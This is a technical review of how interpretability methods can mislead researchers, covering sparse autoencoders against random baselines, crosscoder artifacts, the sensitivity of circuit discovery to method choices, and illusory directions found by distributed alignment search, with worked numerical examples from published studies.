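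The labels can make these latents sound more sophisticated than they are. In one randomized network, the strongest examples for a latent all marked the word "small", and the labeller described it as responding to adjectives of size. Another latent, whose strongest examples all marked "tasks", was labelled as a detector of nouns for "tasks, responsibilities or jobs". A judge given such a description will mostly guess correctly where the latent is active, so the score stays high.

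Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of them still had accurate descriptions. The random networks showed no such trend. Average label scores didn't show this difference, though they distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

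Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with other tests on Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights. The trained model's SAE got only slightly better label scores than the untrained model's, but it did much better on most tests that use labelled concepts. In one test, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it also picked up on gender. They then ablated the latents most related to gender. This improved the classifier's recognition of professions much more with the trained model's SAE than with the untrained model's. Predicting a concept from a single latent also worked much better with the trained model's SAE.

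The untrained model did better on one test, which measures whether ablating the latents for one concept leaves probes for other concepts intact. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the probes on the untrained model were less accurate to begin with. This gap in accuracy also makes the trained model's better results on other tests somewhat less impressive. A probe on the trained model's full activations was right 94% of the time, against 84% for the untrained model, so the trained model's SAE had more information to capture.

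### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues tested the SAE itself, without changing the language model. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, as seems to be true of real concepts. Four SAE designs, all with the correct dictionary size and sparsity, produced reconstructions that captured about 71% of the variation in the activations (the explained variance). TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

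When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

The artificial task may be harder than the real one in one respect, because random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions (typical cosine similarity of about 0.1) than in Gemma's 2,304 (about 0.02). But the artificial concepts occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts, which may make the task easier.

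Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so the researchers compared trained SAEs with partly random versions. In one, the directions were random and fixed, while the encoder learned as usual. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives the results for a BatchTopK SAE in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active at a time.

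| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of a probe on one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automatic labels, the best of these baselines scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained SAE.

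For the editing score, the researchers copied the values of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it avoids side effects, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The 0.55 for random directions is therefore only about 0.05 better than no edit, which makes it much weaker than it looks next to 0.72.

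The version whose directions stayed near random starting points came closest to the trained SAE, but its directions weren't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, which is high in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum similarity of 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to about 0.3. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probe's accuracy was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68, so this freedom to move explains only part of the result.

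Across three layers in two language models, trained SAEs did significantly better than the partly random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the advantage was often small, and a researcher who saw a score of 0.7 on either test could not tell which kind of SAE had produced it. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train these baselines alongside it. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

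### Crosscoders and concepts that look new

Sparsity penalties have also misled researchers who compare two models with a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for both models. Each latent has a single activity z but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. Researchers often use crosscoders to compare a base model, which only continues text, with the chat model that developers made from it. If a latent's base-model direction has almost no length, researchers may infer that chat training introduced the concept.

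In 2025, Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty can create this pattern for concepts that both models have. The original crosscoder charges each latent

λ z (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where d_base and d_chat are its two directions. Suppose that z is 1 and that a concept has strength a in one of the models. The crosscoder picks the length d that minimizes (a − d)² + λd. The answer is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. It is weak in the base model, but the crosscoder makes it look absent.

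A concept that is strong in both models can also appear to be new in the chat model. The penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate latents, one for each model, that are active on the same texts, so it doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting a shared concept into a "chat-only" latent and a "base-only" one.

Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their size. Splitting a shared latent into a pair now uses two of the allowed places instead of one, which discourages splitting. Far fewer latents looked unique to the chat model, because the earlier loss function had produced most of the apparent novelty. Of those that still looked unique, a larger share were specific to the chat model when the researchers checked them against the base model's activations.

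### Do the features describe the computation?

A more basic objection is that when an SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, its loss doesn't depend on how the rest of the network uses them. The SAE may therefore assign latents to directions that later layers don't use, and miss a faint direction that they rely on. The structure it finds may also come from the text. Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself may be sparse, since most words and topics are rare, and that random layers may preserve or even strengthen this sparsity. They add that a random network does perform a simple computation when it passes this structure along, so the SAE might be describing that computation correctly.

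Interventions can partly answer the objection. Ablating the "short" latent changed which letter Gemma preferred, so the model did use that direction. But this is evidence about one latent on one task, and researchers have to collect such evidence separately for each claim. Some researchers train related models to imitate a layer's computation instead of its activations, mainly to build circuits.

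The best evidence that SAEs are useful comes from comparisons with other methods that need no labels. In SAEBench, automatic descriptions fitted SAE latents much better than they fitted neurons or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). Single SAE latents also predicted labelled concepts better than single numbers from the residual stream did. In an earlier study, Karvonen and other researchers tested SAEs on networks trained on chess games, where the known positions of the pieces provide a standard for comparison. The SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from these networks than from random ones.

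SAEs do less well against methods that use labels. Simple baselines beat them on several SAEBench tasks, and a method trained on labelled examples scored 0.87 on the city-editing test. A supervised method is usually better for a concept that researchers can already name and label. An SAE makes more sense when they don't know what to look for, as long as they test the features it finds by other means.

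## Circuits as subsets of a network's parts

Explaining how a network gets from a prompt to an answer takes more than knowing what a feature responds to. Researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behavior. The hypothesis space contains every such subset. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its attention heads and MLP layers, so the number of possible circuits has nearly 9,800 digits. Nobody can test them all, so researchers use shortcuts, and the shortcuts they use affect which circuit they find.

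### Finding a circuit step by step

1. Choose the units. Most researchers use attention heads and MLP layers, with a connection from each one to every later one that can read its output from the residual stream. Others use single neurons or SAE latents.
2. Choose the prompts and a contrast for each. For IOI, the contrast can be the same sentence with three unrelated names.
3. Choose what an ablated connection carries instead of its usual signal. It can carry zeros, an average over many prompts, or the value from the contrast prompt, which researchers call resample ablation.
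4. Choose a score for how well the ablated network reproduces the full one. For IOI, a common score is 100 × (logit gap of the ablated network) / (logit gap of the full network), where the gap is between the right name and the wrong one.
5. Prune. A widely used algorithm called ACDC ablates the connections one at a time. If the output changes by less than a threshold, the connection stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. The connections left at the end are the circuit.

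Testing every connection separately is slow, so some methods use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Others train an on/off switch for each connection. To check the resulting circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see whether the behavior remains, then ablate only the circuit and see whether the behavior disappears.

### How the choices change the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated parts of a network in the same way. Small changes in method often changed a circuit's score considerably. One reason is that the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. The circuit only has to work out the name if the ablated connections carry signals from a contrast sentence, but it also has to handle the grammar if they carry zeros.

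The choice of ablation value can change whether a group of neurons appears to matter. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-option questions about capital cities and picked 12 influential neurons. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from other capital questions changed the preference by at most 1%. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that they carried information about particular capitals. A circuit search would therefore include these neurons if it used zero ablation but leave them out if it used resampling.

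Another choice is whether to test the circuit's connections or its parts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in Pythia, a family of open language models. When they kept only a small set of connections in the version with 1.4 billion weights and ablated the rest, accuracy was about 12%. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any part in the circuit. With that method, accuracy rose to about 97%, mostly because it restored connections that the search had discarded.

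The search method may affect which parts end up in a circuit more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two gradient-based methods by overlap, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

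### Self-repair

Ablation can also miss parts that contribute to a behavior, because the rest of the network may compensate. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. "Name-mover" heads normally help produce the right name. When the researchers ablated them, backup heads that had been largely inactive took over. McGrath and colleagues later described similar compensation for other heads and whole layers, and called it the Hydra effect.

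Suppose a name-mover head adds 3 to the logit gap, and ablating it makes a backup head add 2.5 more than before. The gap falls by only 0.5, so the name-mover seems to contribute a sixth of what it does. If a drop of 0.5 is below the threshold, a pruning algorithm removes the name-mover. The backup head now looks essential, because nothing is left to replace it. The finished circuit includes the backup head but omits the name-mover that the intact network uses.

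A researcher can look for heads that compensate for one another by ablating them in combination, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Ablating one head while holding all later parts at their original values takes less computation and prevents those parts from compensating, but it also blocks any genuine effect the head has through them.

### Every explanation of a very small network

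Even with perfect measurements, many circuits may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with two strategies on networks small enough to try every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

In "where then what", a researcher first finds a circuit and then works out what its parts compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit that treated its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total.

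One neuron can have several interpretations that are each correct for every input. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true, and 2 when both are true. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only activations above 1.5.

In "what then where", a researcher starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that behave like its variables under interchange interventions, using an alignment map to translate between neurons and variables. More than one algorithm can compute XOR. For example, a network could compute "a or b" and "a and b" and check that only the first is true, or it could compute "a without b" and "b without a" and check whether either is true. Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

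XOR has only four possible inputs, so few queries can rule out a wrong explanation. A richer task allows more queries, but a larger network also has more candidate explanations. In these experiments, the number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size.

Méloux and colleagues allow that such explanations may still be useful. If the goal is to predict or control the network, any explanation that does so reliably may be good enough. Identifying the algorithm the network runs requires stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree.

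### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for rival IOI circuits. They trained on/off switches to find one circuit, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. With all other connections set to zero, both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, but they shared only 96. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

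Chen and colleagues argue that such rival circuits coexist in the normal operation of the model, unlike backup heads, which only take over after an ablation, but one of their results makes this less certain. When they removed circuit A and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though the remaining network contained 93% of B's connections. Either B needs the few connections it shares with A, or it works only when most of the network is switched off. In the second case, the search may have assembled a way of doing the task that the intact network doesn't use. This is a real possibility because the search has so many subsets to choose from. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help to test it.

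*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search that left the rest of the network running normally. The researchers took the 14 attention heads of GPT-2 small with the largest individual effects on IOI and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. For each subset, they patched in the heads' outputs from a prompt with a different answer and checked whether the model switched to that answer. They repeated this for five models with the same architecture, all trained the same way except for their random seeds.

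All six models solved the task at least 98.9% of the time. Switching the answer in more than 90% of cases took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. In every model, no other set of that size drawn from the 14 heads was sufficient. In the five seed models, no other pair among all 144 heads was sufficient either.

This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because the queries differ. A few heads may be the only small group that can carry the answer in the intact network, while many larger sets of connections can do the task when everything else is turned off. The group is also unique partly because the researchers looked for the smallest set. They chose the 14 heads for their individual effects, so they may have left out heads that matter only in combination, as self-repair would lead us to expect.

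The size of the smallest set also depends on the cutoff. When He and colleagues required success in 95% of cases instead of 90%, some seed models needed two heads and others three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, although the model's accuracy hardly changed. A small change in one head's effect can move a set across the cutoff, so a different count doesn't necessarily mean a different algorithm.

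Picking the best of many subsets also makes chance successes more likely. He and colleagues set the cutoff half a percentage point above the best subset's true success rate, so any claim to have found a sufficient subset was false. A researcher would still have made that claim 38% of the time when judging by 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000. They therefore developed a statistical test that accounts for the number of candidates, and it produced no such false claims in 3,600 trials on these models.

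### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit can pass the usual tests and still explain little about its task, because the model may need it for every task or because it may change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani measured both problems in five language models on six tasks, which included IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of the examples.

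They then measured consistency, the share of each example's units that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The table gives the results for one of their two search methods.

| Units | Consistency (median) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
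|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were nearly the same for every example of a task, but ablating the circuit for one task, such as addition, typically hurt another task about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, except on IOI, where ablating the task's neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy at all. However, few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

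The difference comes largely from the MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 units that belonged to all six tasks' circuits were MLP layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same layer without using the same neurons. Li and Subramani add that a network may well reuse general-purpose parts, so the overlap could be a real finding about the network. But a list of parts that every task needs doesn't explain how the model does any particular task.

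Researchers hoped SAE latents would be better units than neurons, but in a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, the latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

### Circuits in a replacement model

Some researchers build circuits from a modified copy of the network. They train transcoders, sparse models that each take the input of an MLP layer and predict the layer's output from a few active latents. They then replace the MLP layers with the transcoders and trace how the latents in this replacement model affect one another and the answer. They call the map of these effects an attribution graph.

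A transcoder doesn't match its layer exactly. If m is the layer's true output and m̂ is the transcoder's, the remainder is

e = m − m̂.

Researchers can add e back at each layer so that the replacement model gives the same answer as the original on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence for the graph, because adding e back would produce it with any transcoder, even a useless one. The graph explains only the share of the answer that comes from the latents, since the remainders have no explanation.

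The remainder is also specific to one prompt. Intervening on a latent would change the inputs to the original network's layers, which would change the true remainders. If the replacement model keeps the old remainders, its prediction may be wrong, so researchers have to check it by repeating the intervention in the original network.

The company Goodfire ran such a test on a group of 18 neurons that it had found with an attribution graph. As Yavuz describes it, the model Qwen3-32B answered a *Lion King* riddle with "Scar". After Goodfire removed the group, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91. The group clearly matters, but we can't tell from this test whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether other groups would work as well.

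Yavuz studied this in three smaller models, using questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question. In the *Lion King* example, the simpler question's answer was "Simba", and the patch made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Patching made the model prefer the simpler question's answer for 28 of the 32 questions across the three models, while patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

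Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Such subsets don't have to be separate mechanisms. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by 2 logits, and patching any one of 12 neurons lowers that preference by 0.5. Patching any five will change the answer, and the 12 include two non-overlapping sets of five, although all 12 contribute to the same sum. Yavuz's data are largely consistent with this account. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate subsets were more common when the model's initial preference was weak (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when it was strong). Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the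 exact split deserves less weight than the general pattern.

### Variants of one mechanism

A defender of circuit discovery can similarly argue about whole circuits that the search may find the same mechanism each time and vary only in which interchangeable connections it keeps. Makou and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The words were random, so their meaning didn't matter. In each of five Pythia models, the researchers ran ACDC three times on words from each of four frequency ranges and three times on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits.

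In the largest model, almost all the variation between circuits came from the search itself. Circuits for different frequency ranges looked specialized because their average overlap was only 0.37, but when the researchers repeated the search within one range, the overlap was 0.39.

They then added the connections found only for a particular range to those that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy on that range by 0.756 and on the others by 0.733 on average. Connections that appeared specific to rare words therefore helped with common words almost as much. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that those found in all five lacked. The shared connections also included many of the heads that earlier research had linked to copying.

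This could mean that the tests can't detect different mechanisms, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers with two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt told the network either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different parts for the two rules. The same tests gave very different results on these six networks, where circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21 and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other at all.

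This is good evidence that the Pythia circuits are variants of one copying mechanism, but it is less clear how far the result extends. A second task, making a verb agree with its subject, gave similar results with fewer tests. But copying requires the same rule for every word, so a single mechanism was likely from the start. The circuits also don't specify positions in the text, so two circuits could use the same connection at different places and look identical.

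The argument doesn't work for the XOR network, because two algorithms matched perfectly but differ in their intermediate steps, so they can't both be versions of one mechanism. It's unclear whether the argument works for Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits. These circuits share too few connections to have a large common core, but different connections might still carry out the same steps.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an algorithm without first specifying what it is. They alter parts of each model outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own altered version than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if they always are, and 1 if they are only half the time, as one would expect if the two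 models shared an algorithm.

Among networks built to follow six known algorithms, pairs with the same algorithm scored high, while sorting algorithms averaged 0.01 against counting algorithms. On IOI, pairs of models from different families (GPT-2 and Pythia) averaged only 0.13, while pairs within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

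This method would be harder to apply to rival circuits inside one model, because it relies on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. If a rival circuit runs through those parts, altering them could change the mechanism that the test is supposed to leave alone.

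## Directions found by optimizing an intervention

A circuit consists of the parts of a network behind a behavior, but a single part can carry several kinds of information. To isolate one kind, researchers usually look for a direction in the part's activations. Probes and sparse autoencoders find directions that fit the activations, but the rest of the network may not use those directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids that risk by choosing a direction for its effect on the output. But because it searches for large effects, it can also find directions that change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use.

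### Patching along one direction

Ordinary activation patching overwrites all of a part's activations with values from another run. Patching along one direction overwrites only the amount of that direction. Let a be the part's activations on the prompt the network is running (the base), a′ its activations on another prompt (the source), and v a direction of length 1. The patched activations are

a + (v·a′ − v·a) v,

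where v·a measures how far a extends along v. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

In IOI, researchers might want to isolate the position of the repeated name. In "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the repeated name comes second. An algorithm could solve the task by storing that position and outputting the name in the other one. If someone changed the stored value from "second" to "first", the algorithm would output "John" instead of "Mary". DAS looks for a direction that works like this stored value:

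1. Pick a place in the network and start with a random direction v.
2. Run the network on a base prompt and patch along v from a source prompt.
3. Work out the algorithm's answer when its stored value comes from the source prompt. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the patched network gives to this answer.
4. Adjust v to lower the loss, leave the network's weights alone, and repeat with other pairs of prompts.

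For larger subspaces, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation space and assigns a block of the new axes to each variable of the algorithm. Researchers then score the result on new pairs by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), here the share of patched runs in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

### Combining a disconnected and a dormant direction

A patch along v can change the output as intended only if the two prompts differ along v and the rest of the network responds to changes along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources. Suppose the part's activations contain two directions at right angles:

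- A disconnected direction differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the network responds to it.
- A dormant direction has the same value on both prompts, but the output would change if it took another value.

Patching along either one alone does nothing. Now let v be an equal mixture, (v_disc + v_dorm)/√2, and let Δ be the difference between the prompts along v_disc. The prompts then differ by Δ/√2 along v, so the patch adds

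(Δ/√2) v = (Δ/2) v_disc + (Δ/2) v_dorm.

The first term doesn't affect the output. The second changes the output by pushing the dormant direction to a value that it doesn't normally take. If v instead lies at an angle α from v_disc, the push is Δ cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°. Maximizing the effect over these two directions will therefore mix them equally.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units. It multiplies its input x by w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden activations (x, 0, x), then weights them by w₂ = (0, 2, 1) to get 2 × 0 + x = x, so its output equals its input. Unit h₃ carries the signal, h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5.

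| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the mixture, v is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs' projections onto v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃. This happens for any two inputs, so both directions would have an IIA of 100%, and testing more pairs would not distinguish them.

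### The name's position in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small handles the position of the repeated name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add this information to the residual stream, and the name-mover heads read it in later layers. The layer-8 MLP, which lies between them, seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in this MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the logit gap between the two names. A 100% reduction closes the average gap, and a larger reduction makes the model favor the other name on average.

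| What they patched | Cut in the logit gap | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
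| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

This MLP layer computes 3,072 neuron activations and compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. The disconnected part of the learned direction had no effect by itself, but removing it eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. We would expect this if patching along the learned direction had activated a dormant direction.

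The researchers also ran the search on a null model, a copy of the MLP layer with random weights. They trained a direction in the copy, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the copy's output to the real layer's output. This direction had an even stronger effect than the one in the trained layer. A random layer can still pass on information about the name's position from the residual stream, but its weights were never trained to use that information. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such directions in most MLP layers between two model components that communicate through the residual stream. They found more of them when patching facts in GPT-2 XL, and linked these to small edits of the model's weights.

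They judge the direction in the residual stream to be largely faithful. Its effect remained when they removed the part that the name movers ignore. It was also close to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that supply the position information write to it. Every later computation at the final position reads from the residual stream, so none can bypass the patch. They recommend searching for directions in such bottlenecks and checking more than their effect on the output.

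### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that good explanations also fail the test for it, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the effect survives. Their example is h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the three-unit network. Changes along (0, −1, 2) don't affect the output, because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. Removing the disconnected part of h₃ = (0, 0, 1), which is (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a rise that is 20% of the original effect.

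However, that 20% depends on the length of the remainder. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch gives 5 again and h₃ passes the test. Contrary to the reply's prediction, rescaling removes the loss instead of increasing it. But the mixture of h₁ and h₂ then passes as well, because the output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so h₃ and the mixture both leave a remainder that points along (0, 2, 1). The example therefore still supports the reply's conclusion that the test can't distinguish the true unit from the mixture in this network.

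Wu and colleagues also argue that a faithful direction will usually have some disconnected part, because inputs vary in many ways and the resulting activations can vary in ways that later layers don't read. They agree that the pattern in MLP layers is probably common, but regard it as a fact about how networks represent things.

They next argue that a network can have several correct descriptions, which Makelov and colleagues concede for their own example. We can describe the hidden activations with a rotated set of axes, the first of which is the mixture of h₁ and h₂. For an input of 1, the activations on the new axes are 0.71, −1.22 and 0, and the output weights them by 1.41, 0 and 1.73. The mixture now carries the whole signal, the second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. In these coordinates, h₃ is a combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction. The network computes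 the same function under both descriptions, so h₃ is the "true" carrier only if we have a reason to prefer the original units.

Makelov and colleagues answer that real transformers give a reason to reject a rotation that makes their MLP direction look natural. Such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer's activations with the residual stream, and there is a lot of evidence that attention heads and MLP layers do different jobs. They also consider whether the MLP layer contains two real signals that cancel, which would explain why patching the whole layer has so little effect. They find it implausible that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. Both answers are reasonable, but they rest on what seems likely and don't prove that the MLP direction is false.

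The rest of the reply concerns the experiments:

- **The score.** An IIA of 4.2% would normally count as a failure to find anything. In an earlier study of the language model Alpaca, the developers of DAS got about 85%.
- **The logit gap.** A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the gap without changing anything of interest.
- **The facts.** In the experiment on GPT-2 XL, each direction was the product of training on a single pair of facts, and the test used the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and many directions could do that.

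The criticism of the factual experiment seems right, because one pair is far too few tests for a search through thousands of dimensions. It doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested each direction on new names, objects and sentence templates. The point about the logit gap is also weaker there. The average gap was about 3.3, so the right name was about 27 times as likely as the wrong one, and cutting the gap by 46.7% would reduce that to about 6 times. The answer rarely changes, but the effect is substantial for one direction in one layer.

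Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The two groups therefore largely agree that in GPT-2 small the residual stream carries the name's position and the MLP layer hardly does. Requiring a high IIA would have kept a researcher from being misled by the MLP direction, but it would not have helped in the three-unit network, where the mixture scores 100%. Success after training is thus not enough to show that a network uses a direction, and the network may still use a direction that has a large disconnected part.

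### Departures from normal activations

The dormant direction matters only because the patch gives it a value that ordinary inputs never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoders, also produce activations that differ from ordinary ones. This is likely when a patch combines coordinates from different activations. For example, if normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

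Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones. A departure is harmless to most claims if the rest of the network gives the same output with or without it. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning some part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. In one of their examples, a small network assigns inputs to class A or class B, and one of its units computes

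ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The normal activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit is at 0 for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit rises to 0.5. The network now outputs "A", but only because of a unit that no normal input activates.

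This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control the network, but it undermines the claim that the network normally recognizes class A this way. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls patched activations towards normal ones with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced the departures without lowering IIA. They caution that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways.

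The three-unit network shows that distance from normal activations is a poor guide to whether a patch is misleading. Its normal activations always have the form (x, 0, x). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 away from the nearest normal activations. The misleading mixture gives (3, 2, 1), which is closer, at 2.4.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same problem in language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which patches depended on them. In one task, the model continued a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". When the pathways worked through unusual activity in individual neurons, they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes. Two common measures of distance from normal activations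 were worse than chance at identifying successes that needed a planted pathway, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46.

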